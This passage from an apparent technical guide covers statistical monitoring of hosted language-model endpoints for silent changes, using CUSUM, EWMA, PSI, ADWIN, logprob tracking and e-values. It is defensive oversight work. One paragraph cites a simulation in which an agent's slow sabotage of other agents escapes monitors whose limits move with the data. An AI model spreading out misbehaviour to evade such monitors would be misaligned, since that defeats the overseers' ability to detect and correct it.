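A rule that gives an alarm after a single high reading can have the same average run length of 8,420 checks if its threshold is higher. With normal noise, that threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above the average. The change that exceeds the 5% threshold 60% of the time exceeds the higher threshold only 4% of the time, so the single-reading rule takes about 26 checks to detect it, while the persistence rule takes about 9. For a change of five standard deviations, however, the single-reading rule usually gives an alarm at the first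 check, while the persistence rule needs at least three. An operator can run both rules together and accept roughly two false alarms a year.

Persistence rules miss changes that end before the required number of exceedances has occurred. The July 2025 update to Grok was live for 16 hours, so a daily monitor that required three exceedances could not have detected it.

Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter persistence rule in their 23-day live test of B3IT, the method that tracks prompts with tied tokens. They counted a change if the average distance from the baseline stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. They chose 0.5 because it is roughly the distance when a prompt that split evenly between two tokens starts returning only one. With five evenly tied prompts and three replies to each, an unchanged endpoint would reach 0.5 only if all three replies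 matched on every prompt, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per day. Sampling noise would almost never keep the distance that high for four days running, though a temporary switch of hardware might. The rule could not detect changes in the first or last few days of the test.

#### Overlapping windows

These figures apply to independent checks, and checks with overlapping windows are not independent. Suppose a monitor averages the last 24 hourly readings and checks the average every hour. Consecutive averages share 23 readings, so one unusual reading affects 24 checks, and the correlation between neighbouring averages is 23/24, or about 0.96.

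With normally distributed noise and a 5% threshold, the check after an exceedance is also an exceedance 76% of the time. The monitor still averages 438 exceedances a year, but they come in about 100 clusters, which helps an operator who treats each cluster as one alarm. The clustering also makes it much less useful to require three exceedances in a row before raising an alarm. At least 2.6% of all checks are the third or later exceedance in a row, compared with 0.0125% if checks were independent.

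Overlapping windows also affect detection times. The first few averages after a change consist mostly of readings from before it, so the power starts low and rises as the window fills with new readings. An operator can avoid the overlap by counting only exceedances from separate windows, but with 24-hour windows, three exceedances take three days. It is often simpler to run the complete rule on a long stretch of normal data and count the alarms.

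### Changes too small to matter

With enough replies, a monitor can detect a change that nobody would notice. If the pharmacy chain collected 5,000 replies each morning, a rise in refusals from 6% to 7% would be about three standard errors, but the chain may not want an alarm for one extra refusal per 100 replies.

A monitoring team could set a minimum effect size of 3 percentage points above the 6% baseline, so that only a refusal rate above 9% counts as a problem. A strict version of this rule requires evidence that the true rate exceeds 9%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the measured rate must then be at least 1.64 standard errors above 9%. The table treats the 6% baseline as exactly known.

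| Replies per round | Lowest reading that shows any rise | Lowest reading that shows a rise of more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.6% | 9.7% |

With 200 replies, the stricter rule would catch a true rate of 12% on only 45% of mornings. A looser rule requires a statistically significant rise and a reading of at least 9%. It detects changes sooner, but some of its alarms will come from true rises of less than 3 points.

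Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, developed a version with two limits for banks that sort borrowers into risk grades. It works equally well for replies sorted into categories. Their statistic is

PRS = Σⱼ (p̂ⱼ − p₀ⱼ)²/p₀ⱼ,

where p₀ⱼ is the baseline share in category j and p̂ⱼ the current share. The operator chooses a tolerable shift δ per category and a larger shift, Mδ, that should not go unnoticed. The two limits divide the results into green, amber and red, and each has its own error rate. In their examples, M is 2, a shift of δ gives a red result at most 5% of the time, and a shift of 2δ gives a green result about 10% of the time.

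For 50 borrowers in five equal grades, δ was 4 percentage points, or two borrowers per grade. Counts per grade of 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14 were rated green; counts of 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14 were rated amber; and counts of 2, 5, 13, 14 and 16 were rated red.

Potgieter and colleagues recommend making the tolerance δ proportional to the standard error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 grades, δ was only 0.15 percentage points, and a change that small is unlikely to matter in practice. This default keeps their approximation valid but weakens the claim to separate practical from statistical importance. An operator who cares about a 3-point change should fix the tolerance at 3 points and set the limits by simulation.

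#### Different limits for different harms

The smallest change that matters depends on the behaviour. The pharmacy chain might choose these limits for its daily monitor:

| Behaviour | Smallest change that matters | Accepted false alarms per year | Probability per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dosing advice | one reply that a pharmacist confirms | 12 | 3.3% |
| Refusal of ordinary questions | 3 points | 2 | 0.55% |
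| Wrong formatting | 10 points | 0.5 | 0.14% |

A missed dosing error could injure someone, so the chain accepts one false alarm a month from the dosing check and has a pharmacist read the replies. Across all the behaviours, it should expect 14.5 false alarms a year, whether or not the behaviours are correlated. If this is too many, the chain can allow fewer false alarms for refusals or collect more replies without weakening the dosing check.

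### The Population Stability Index

Banks often monitor changes in their borrowers with the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares the shares of two samples in B bins. A language-model monitor could apply it to reply lengths or kinds of reply. If p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ are the baseline and current shares in bin i, then

PSI = Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)(ln p̂ᵢ − ln q̂ᵢ).

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants investigation, and anything above 0.25 warrants action. Potgieter and colleagues trace these limits to an example in E. M. Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objected that banks use them without reference to false alarms or missed changes.

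A short calculation shows how much the index varies by chance. If both samples come from the same population, p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ are both close to the true share pᵢ, and the difference between their logarithms is about (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)/pᵢ. Each bin therefore contributes about (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)²/pᵢ. With m baseline replies and n new ones, the expected value of (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/m + 1/n). Dividing by pᵢ and adding up the bins gives

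expected PSI = (B − 1)(1/m + 1/n).

With 10 bins and 100 replies in each window, an unchanged model has an average score of 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which is well above the limit for investigation.

The full result, which Yurdakul later proved with Naranjo, is that the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/m + 1/n). It gives these figures for 10 bins and an unchanged model:

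| Replies per window | Expected PSI | Limit for 5% false alarms | Chance of passing 0.1 | Chance of passing 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.3% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that the correct limit falls as the sample size grows and rises with the number of groups.

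Simulations support the formula for moderate sample sizes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, compared pairs of samples from identical populations, with 200 to 1,000 observations in each sample. A nominal 5% test raised false alarms in 3.9 to 6.4% of comparisons. One of their checks is less convincing, because they give an expected index of 0.018 for two samples of 500, but their formula gives 0.036.

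The approximation is less accurate for small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated comparisons of one sample of 50 with a fixed baseline, using 10 equal bins. The multiplier is 1/50, the same 0.02 as for two samples of 100, so the formula predicts that 19% of unchanged samples will exceed 0.25, but 23.6% did in the simulation.

With large samples, by contrast, the conventional limits can miss a real shift. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated a population whose true index was 0.1, samples of 500 in 10 bins gave an index above 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. A larger sample brings the measured index closer to 0.1, which makes an alarm at 0.25 even less likely.

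The limits also do not match what matters to the pharmacy chain. If it uses two bins, refusals and answers, and refusals double from 6% to 12%, the index is

0.06 × ln(12/6) + 0.06 × ln(94/88) = 0.046,

which counts as little change. The refusal rate would have to reach about 15.5% to give an index of 0.1 and 22.5% to give 0.25. A limit in percentage points is easier to relate to the harm.

A single sparse bin can also dominate the index and trigger a false alarm, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). If a bin is empty in one sample, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so programmers often substitute a small number. If 5 of 100 new replies fall into a bin that was empty in the baseline, that bin adds 0.31 to the index when the zero is replaced with 0.0001, but 0.19 when it is replaced with 0.001, so the choice of constant alone can decide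 whether the index passes 0.25.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise merging bins until each has at least five expected observations, or using a permutation test. They recommend at least 400 observations per sample for the chi-square limits. For smaller samples they prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample with the average of the two and so still works when a bin is empty in only one of them. On an unchanged population it is about one eighth of the PSI, so limits of 0.1 and 0.25 would be far too high for it. It is also less sensitive in small samples. With 200 observations per sample, it detected a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the PSI.

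### Logprob tracking on 189 live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues combined a statistical and a practical limit when they ran logprob tracking on live endpoints. They queried 189 endpoints every hour and applied these steps to each:

1. Compare the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, using the statistic S, the average absolute difference in the tokens' mean log probabilities.
2. Calculate the running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 values.
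3. Report a change if S is at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and also above 1.0.

The first condition is meant to prevent false alarms on endpoints whose log probabilities always vary a lot. The second filters out small shifts. When S is 1.0, a typical token on the list has become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

The observation periods total 42.8 endpoint-years. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. The table shows the six providers with the most endpoints.

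| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six suspected changes, so zero is unlikely to be due to chance. They may have been more stable, but an endpoint with noisier log probabilities needs a larger shift to pass the 12-standard-deviation limit, so the counts are not a fair ranking of providers.

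#### Unknown error rates

The team could not calculate a false-alarm rate because they did not know which of the 37 alarms came from real changes. They also could not calculate the share of changes the rule missed, because they had no list of all the real changes. No provider they contacted confirmed or denied a specific change. Nebius said that it makes changes regularly, but this does not show that any of its seven alarms was correct.

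Other evidence supports some of the alarms. On Crusoe's DeepSeek-R1 endpoint, the most likely first token was different after the flagged moment. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, which would be unlikely if both were noise.

Setting the limit at 12 standard deviations does not by itself rule out frequent false alarms. If S followed a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, noise would almost never reach the limit. Without an assumption about the distribution, the only guarantee is that noise reaches it in at most 1 of 145 checks, or up to 60 times a year with hourly checks. The standard deviation is also uncertain, because consecutive values of S share most of their replies. A hundred hourly values cover about six days, which is only three separate 48-hour comparisons, so an unusually calm week could make the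 limit too low.

Even if all 37 alarms were false, there was at most about one false alarm per 10,000 hourly checks. The alarm count puts no upper limit on missed changes, and the rule clearly misses some kinds of change, such as slow drift. If log probabilities drifted steadily by a total of 3 over 30 days, neighbouring 24-hour windows would differ by only 0.1, and S would never approach 1.0.

#### Why the benchmark result does not apply

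Logprob tracking had an AUC of 0.915 on the TinyChange benchmark. The AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, including ones that would cause false alarms in half of all checks. The live rule uses a single, very strict threshold, so the AUC is not the share of changes it catches.

Two invented cases show that such a rule could detect almost no changes or most of them at the same AUC. In the first, all changes are equally hard to detect, and S is normally distributed with the same spread before and after a change. With an AUC of 0.915, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect 62% of changes, and one with a 0.01% rate would detect 4%. A threshold of 12 standard deviations would detect practically none. In the second case, 83% of changes are enormous and the other 17% have no effect on S. The AUC is again 0.915, but the threshold of 12 standard deviations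 would detect 83% of the changes.

The benchmark also compared two sets of 10 replies, each from one fixed model, while the live rule compared two sets of 24 from neighbouring days. The larger samples make the live comparison more precise, but requiring S to exceed 1.0 still excludes small changes. The benchmark showed that log probabilities can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but it did not test whether the live rule would flag one.

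## Choosing the window

Chauvin and colleagues' live rule combined readings in windows of 24, but a monitor could also use windows of 5 or 500. A longer window averages out more noise and can reveal smaller changes. However, old readings also stay in the window for longer after a change, which delays the alarm.

### The sliding mean

The simplest window is a sliding mean, the average of the last W readings:

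M = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋W₊₁)/W.

If the readings are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the mean over a window of W readings has standard deviation σ/√W. After a lasting change of size δ, the new readings replace the old ones one at a time, so after m new readings the mean has moved by only δm/W on average.

Suppose the alarm limit is z standard deviations of the mean, or zσ/√W, away from the baseline. The mean reaches it on average when δm/W = zσ/√W, which gives an approximate delay of

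m = zσ√W/δ readings.

The window holds only W readings, so m cannot exceed W. The smallest usable window is therefore

W = (zσ/δ)².

For example, suppose a monitor sends one probe per round and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The pass rate is 95%, so σ = √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.218, and the operator sets z = 3. The table shows how many probes it takes for the mean to reach the limit after the pass rate falls by different amounts.

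| Window | Distance to the limit | Fall of 20 points | Fall of 10 points | Fall of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.6 points | 15 probes | not reached | not reached |
| 43 | 10.0 points | 21 probes | 43 probes | not reached |
| 100 | 6.5 points | 33 probes | 65 probes | not reached |
| 400 | 3.3 points | 65 probes | 131 probes | 262 probes |

If the pass rate falls from 95% to 85%, a window of 20 probes is too short, because the limit is 14.6 points below 95% and the fall is only 10 points. A window of 43 is just long enough. A window of 100 takes about 65 probes to detect the fall, but it can also detect a fall of 7 points. The probe interval determines how many hours those 65 probes take.

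"Just suffices" means that a window full of new readings has about an even chance of passing the limit. For an 80% chance, the window must also allow for noise after the change, when the standard deviation of one probe is σ₁ = 0.357:

W = ((zσ + 0.84σ₁)/δ)² = 91.

The formulas also work for readings that combine many replies. The pharmacy chain's morning readings have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the chain wants to detect a rise of 3 points. With z = 3, the smallest usable window is (3 × 1.7/3)² = 2.9 readings, so its three-morning window is just long enough.

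A window can perform worse than this when neighbouring readings are correlated or a change is short-lived. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.3 and fades steadily with distance, the mean is about as noisy as one based on half as many independent readings. If the provider reverses a change of size δ after D readings, the mean of the last W readings moves by at most δD/W. With a window of 100, a 10-point fall that lasts for 50 readings moves the mean by only 5 points and will probably go unnoticed.

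### Exact limits for rare failures

The value z = 3 is supposed to give a false-alarm probability of 0.13% per check, but this assumes a normal distribution. Counts of rare failures have a longer upper tail. The exact probability of at least k failures in W independent probes, each of which fails with probability q, is

P = Σⱼ₌ₖᵂ C(W, j) qʲ(1 − q)ᵂ⁻ʲ,

where C(W, j) is the number of ways to choose j probes from W. For the same example, this gives:

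| Window | Failures that pass the limit | False-alarm probability per check | Chance of an alarm once all readings are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 35% |
| 43 | 7 | 0.5% | 47% |
| 100 | 12 | 0.4% | 84% |

With a window of 20 probes, false alarms are 12 times as likely as intended. Restoring the intended rate would mean raising the alarm only after six failures, but a model that passes 85% of probes would fail six or more in only 7% of full windows.

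The problem is worse for rarer failures. If a probe normally fails once in 100 times, the three-standard-deviation limit for a window of 20 is two failures, which an unchanged endpoint reaches in 1.7% of windows. A window of 100 is no better, with a limit of four failures and a probability of 1.8%. An operator should instead set the limit at the smallest k for which the exact probability of k or more failures is acceptably low, then use the same formula with the higher failure rate to check that the monitor can still detect the change.

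### Fixed, adjacent and rolling baselines

The calculations above treat the baseline as exactly known. If it is an average of B readings, the standard deviation of the difference between window and baseline is

σ√(1/W + 1/B).

A fixed baseline can be long enough to make 1/B negligible. Two adjacent windows, such as the latest 100 readings and the 100 before them, have B = W, so the noise is √2 times as large. Each window then needs at least 86 readings, instead of 43, to detect the 10-point fall.

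Comparing adjacent windows cancels slow background variation, because it affects both windows almost equally. In Chauvin and colleagues' rule, each window contains 24 hourly readings, so both include the same daily cycle. A weekly cycle does not cancel, since one window may cover a Sunday and the other a Monday.

A monitor that compares adjacent windows also has only a limited time to detect a sudden change. The difference between the windows grows until the newer one contains only readings taken after the change, then shrinks to zero as the older one fills with them too. A monitor that misses the peak will probably never report the change.

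Gradual drift is even harder to detect by comparing adjacent windows. If the pass rate falls steadily by 10 points over 1,000 probes, two adjacent windows of 100 probes differ by only 1 point on average, far below their limit of 9.2 points. A window of the same size compared with a fixed baseline reaches its 6.5-point limit after about 700 probes.

A rolling baseline, such as the 500 readings before the latest 100, is a compromise. In the gradual fall above, the average of the baseline and the average of the latest 100 readings would differ by 3 points, which is below the limit of 7.2. This monitor would miss the drift too, because the baseline would fall almost as fast as the latest readings.

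Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared fixed and moving windows in a simulated group of agents that exchange information. Limits calculated from a fixed period caused repeated alarms as the agents learned new facts, while limits calculated from the previous 200 steps mostly avoided them. But when one agent shifted over 800 steps to giving the others a useless stock phrase, the moving limits shifted too and mostly missed the change. They easily detected the same sabotage when it took only 10 steps. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate change and missing slow sabotage.

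A fixed baseline is the better default for an endpoint because a hosted model under a fixed name is not supposed to learn between probe rounds. If an endpoint's readings vary over time, comparing adjacent windows as well can help catch sudden changes.

### Counting readings or hours

A count-based window holds the last W readings, however long they took to collect. Its noise stays the same, but if the endpoint rejects many requests, the window covers a longer period and reacts more slowly. A time-based window always covers the same number of hours, which makes it easy to include whole days or weeks, but it may contain fewer readings than usual.

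The threshold has to allow for missing readings. If half of the requests in a 24-hour window fail, the mean is 1.4 times as noisy. A limit that was three standard deviations away is then 2.1 away, and the false-alarm probability rises from 0.13% to 1.7%. The monitor can recalculate the limit from the number of readings it has and raise no alarm below a minimum number.

An operator can also run short and long windows together. In the pass-rate example, they might use windows of 20 and 100 probes and divide the permitted false-alarm probability between them, which raises z from 3 to 3.2. By the normal approximation, the short window then detects a 30-point fall after about 10 probes, compared with 22 for the long window alone. A 10-point fall takes about 70 probes to detect instead of 65.

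*MOSS* (2026) describes a production system that uses a language model to score an online shop's product recommendations every four hours. The system therefore monitors live output rather than fixed probes. One check compares the current run with the previous seven days, or about 42 runs, and issues a warning if the mean score has dropped by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Another compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average and issues a warning at a gap of 1 point. Both checks also have limits for the share of poor scores. The system issues no drift alerts until the oldest baseline record is at least three days old.

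The second check is meant to catch gradual decline, but it would miss much of it. The midpoints of the 7-day and 30-day windows are 11.5 days apart, so in a steady decline scores would have to fall by about 2.6 points a month to produce a 1-point gap between the two averages. A fall of 2 points a month would never trigger the score warning, although the limits on poor scores might catch it. The operators chose the thresholds by judgement, and *MOSS* leaves measuring detection delay and false alarms to future work.

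### EWMA: giving recent readings more weight

A sliding mean gives its oldest reading the same weight as its newest and then drops it altogether. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces to Roberts (1959), fades readings out gradually. Its update rule is

Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁,

and it starts at the baseline mean. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives the average a longer memory. After many readings, its standard deviation settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), the same as for a sliding mean with W = (2 − λ)/λ.

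The operator chooses λ and z, the number of standard deviations at which the limit is set. With λ = 0.02 and z = 3, the EWMA is as noisy as a sliding mean of 99 probes. After the fall from 95% to 85%, the EWMA reaches its limit in about 53 probes on average, compared with 65 for the sliding mean, because it gives the newest readings more weight.

Textbook settings may not suit single pass-or-fail probes. An example in Rogue Wave's charting documentation uses λ = 0.10 and z = 2.7. In the pass-rate example, those settings put the limit 13.5 points from the baseline, so a 10-point change would not reach it. A 10-point fall is less than half of one probe's standard deviation, so detecting it requires a longer memory, meaning a smaller λ. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* provides tables for choosing λ and z from a desired average run length, but they assume independent readings, typically with a normal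 distribution.

### CUSUM: adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, needs no fixed window. Each reading adds to a running total according to how much better the changed distribution explains it than the baseline does:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]).

Here f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the reading before and after the change. For a pass rate that falls from 95% to 85%, the steps are

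- failure: ln(0.15/0.05) = +1.10
- pass: ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11.

About ten passes cancel one failure. The total cannot go below zero, so a long run of passes does not offset later failures. The average step is −0.05 on an unchanged endpoint and +0.07 after the change.

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If h = 5.3, five failures in a row trigger an alarm, as do seven failures spread over 28 probes. The averages below come from an exact calculation that starts from a total of zero and rounds the steps to a ratio of 10 to 1.

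| Threshold h | Probes until a false alarm | Probes until the fall to 85% is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 680 | 39 |
| 4.4 | 2,100 | 54 |
| 5.3 | 5,200 | 66 |

Raising the threshold by 1.1, the amount one failure adds, triples the time between false alarms and adds about 15 probes to the detection delay. This agrees with *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which reports that when false alarms are rare, the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average time between them.

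Xie and colleagues also show that Cₜ equals the largest total over all windows that end at the latest reading, including an empty one. CUSUM therefore resets the length of its window at every check. This is only a small advantage if the operator already has a suitable window. The 100-probe window with a limit of 12 failures gives a false alarm roughly every 5,000 probes and takes about 70 probes to detect the fall, so CUSUM with h = 5.3 is only slightly faster.

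For readings with a roughly normal distribution, the usual version adds up standardised deviations and subtracts an allowance k each time. To detect a rise, the rule is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ₀)/σ − k),

where μ₀ is the baseline mean. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, gives k = 0.5 as the typical value, which suits a change of one standard deviation, and uses h = 5 as its default. An operator can instead choose k and h together from the average run lengths they give with and without a change, which SAS lists as one of three main design methods.

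With μ₀ = 6%, σ = 1.7 points and these usual values, the pharmacy chain's total would be zero on day 20. The 12% reading on day 21 would raise it to 3.0, and the 14% reading on day 22 would raise it to 7.2, above the threshold of 5. The alarm would come on the same morning as with the three-day average.

#### What the optimality result promises

In 1971, Lorden proposed comparing procedures with at least a given average run length by their worst-case average delay, taken over both the time of the change and the readings before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the smallest possible as false alarms become very rare. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on this measure for any average run length.

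The proof assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. An operator rarely knows the distribution after the change. If the pass rate falls to 91% instead of 85%, the average step of the CUSUM above is still slightly negative, so it raises an alarm only when failures happen to cluster. An operator who also wants to catch this smaller fall could run a second CUSUM designed for it.

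CUSUM may not have the shortest delay in typical cases either. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes minimising the average delay for every possible time of change as more natural than preparing for the worst possible readings. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures* (2009) explains that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the smallest average delay when a change comes after a long period of monitoring. Xie and colleagues point to a rule that uses only the latest reading, which gives the best chance of catching a change at the first reading after it.

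Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as a possible improvement to logprob tracking but did not test it.

### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN: no fixed baseline

The Page–Hinkley test resembles CUSUM but compares each reading with the average of all readings so far, x̄ₜ. To detect a fall, it uses

Hₜ = max(0, Hₜ₋₁ + x̄ₜ − xₜ − d).

It has two tuning values, the tolerance d and the alarm threshold. *FLAME* (2024), a paper on detecting drift in models trained across many devices, notes that a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more changes. With an average pass rate of 95% and a tolerance of 5 points, a failure adds 0.90 and a pass subtracts 0.10, nearly the same ratio as in the CUSUM example.

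However, the running average gradually moves toward the new pass rate. Suppose the pass rate falls to 85% after 200 probes. At first the total grows by 0.05 per probe on average. 100 probes after the drop, the running average has fallen by 3.3 points and the growth has slowed to 0.017 per probe. The growth stops 200 probes after the drop. An operator can prevent this by replacing x̄ₜ with a fixed baseline mean.

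ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, lets the window grow while the readings look stable. After each new reading it does the following:

1. Split the window into an older part with n₀ readings and a newer part with n₁, trying every possible split.
2. Compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If they differ by more than a limit ε, report a change, discard the older part and test the remaining window again.

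The limit is

ε = √((2/m)s² ln(2/α′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/α′),

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and s² is the variance of the readings in the whole window. The operator sets one sensitivity value α between 0 and 1, and α′ = α/ln(n₀ + n₁) allows for the many splits. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) lists guarantees on false alarms and missed changes among ADWIN's attractions, along with its ability to handle any real-valued readings.

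This flexibility makes ADWIN slower than a method designed for a particular change. With α = 0.002 and 1,000 readings at 95%, ADWIN takes about 280 new probes to report the fall to 85%, compared with 66 in the last CUSUM example. ADWIN is better suited to gradual drift than a pair of short adjacent windows, because its window can grow long enough to include the earlier behaviour.

ADWIN discards old readings because it was designed to keep an up-to-date average. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that the error of this average, c readings after a sudden change, is at most about 1/√c, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if some old readings remain in the window. For a drift monitor, though, the discarded readings show the model's normal behaviour, so the operator would need to store them separately.

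### When the readings do not follow the failure

All of these methods assume that the readings move when the behaviour changes. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested a case where this assumption is doubtful, though the study concerns drift within a conversation rather than changes at an endpoint. At each of 100 turns, three models, including GPT-4o-mini, answered a question with an exact answer about a changing state, such as the stock in several warehouses. When the models were given the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When they were instead given a correct summary of the current state at each turn, their accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65 to 71%.

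A deployed system has no access to the correct answers, so Şenol looked for scores that might warn of the decline. Two that need no answer key are coherence, which measures whether consecutive steps of the reasoning contradict each other, and stability, which measures how similar repeated replies are. He averaged the scores over windows of 10, 20 and 30 turns and applied CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA, ADWIN and DDM. He calibrated the thresholds on streams without a scheduled change, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of them. No test met all three conditions for an early warning: the alarm had to come before the alarm for accuracy itself, keep to that false-alarm rate and repeat across models.

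During the long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. In a replay of a separate experiment with short maths tasks, its coherence and stability both rose when accuracy fell. A model that has adopted a wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently, so its replies may look more orderly as they become less accurate.

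Some of the failures came from the windows and the small amount of data. The main monitor first filled a window of 20 turns and then ignored the next 20 window values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A later CUSUM without this delay caught some simulated changes that the main monitor had missed. In other simulations, a single conversation gave an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 50 points. Pooling the same turn from 18 conversations reduced the drop needed to 10 points.

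The ADWIN program also mistakenly left out the variance term of the limit and never raised an alarm. Correcting the error did not change the conclusions, but an operator who saw no alarms might have assumed the model was stable. It is worth testing a detector on readings with a known change before relying on it.

These were small or older models, and in the long conversations, only GPT-4o-mini had complete results for the scores that need repeated replies. An endpoint monitor also has the advantage that it can start each probe in a fresh conversation and collect readings for months. But more readings only reduce σ/√W. If a score does not change when answers get worse, δ is zero and the smallest usable window, (zσ/δ)², is infinite. If the score improves instead, a monitor that checks only for falls will not raise an alarm, whatever its window. In either case, the operator needs a different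 score, such as correctness on probes with known answers.

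## Accumulating evidence over repeated checks

An operator can avoid choosing a window by running an ordinary significance test on all the replies so far after every round, but each test is another chance for a false alarm. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for monitoring AI systems, gives the probability of at least one false alarm in t independent checks as 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, where α is the false-alarm probability of each check. When the data accumulate, the probability rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their replies.

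| Number of 5% tests | False-alarm probability, new replies each time | False-alarm probability, all replies so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 53% |

The right-hand column assumes normally distributed readings, rounds of equal size and a known baseline. As replies accumulate on an unchanged endpoint, the measured difference from the baseline shrinks, but so does its standard error. The ratio of the two keeps fluctuating and eventually passes 1.96. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe the same problem in a psychology laboratory, where a researcher recalculates the p-value after every few subjects and stops as soon as it is low enough. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

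### Betting against "no change"

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against "no change" whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. It can be understood as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 unit and betting that the endpoint has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's gambler suspects that the refusal rate has risen from 6% to 12%. For each reply, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by 0.12/0.06 = 2 if the reply is a refusal and by 0.88/0.94 = 0.936 if it is an answer. On an unchanged endpoint the expected factor is

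0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1,

so the gambler can't expect to gain. On a morning with 12 refusals in 200 replies, 1 unit shrinks to 0.017. On day 21, the first morning after the provider's edit, there were 24 refusals, and 1 unit would have grown to

2²⁴ × (0.88/0.94)¹⁷⁶ ≈ 152.

These factors are the ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds up. The calculation treats the replies as independent and the 6% as exactly known.

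Ville's inequality limits how lucky the gambler can be. If the gambler starts with 1 unit and each new bet is fair given everything seen so far, then on an unchanged endpoint

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 20. Suppose the gambler stops at that point. No stopping rule can raise the expected result of fair bets above 1, but if the gambler had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, the expected result would exceed 20 × 5% = 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% across all the checks the monitor ever makes, however often the operator looks.

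Checking often doesn't necessarily require more data. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test of whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. A fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that stops when money bet against the fair coin reaches 20 times the starting stake or falls to 0.05 times took an average of 138 tosses for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. A drift monitor benefits only from the saving on the biased coin, which corresponds to a changed model, because it has to keep running while nothing has changed.

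Like a CUSUM designed for a large change, this bet can miss a smaller one. If the refusal rate rises only to 8%, the bet typically loses money. The usual remedy is to divide the starting unit among bets on changes of different sizes and add up the results. The total is still an e-value, and the best bet eventually makes up most of it.

### Turning p-values into e-values

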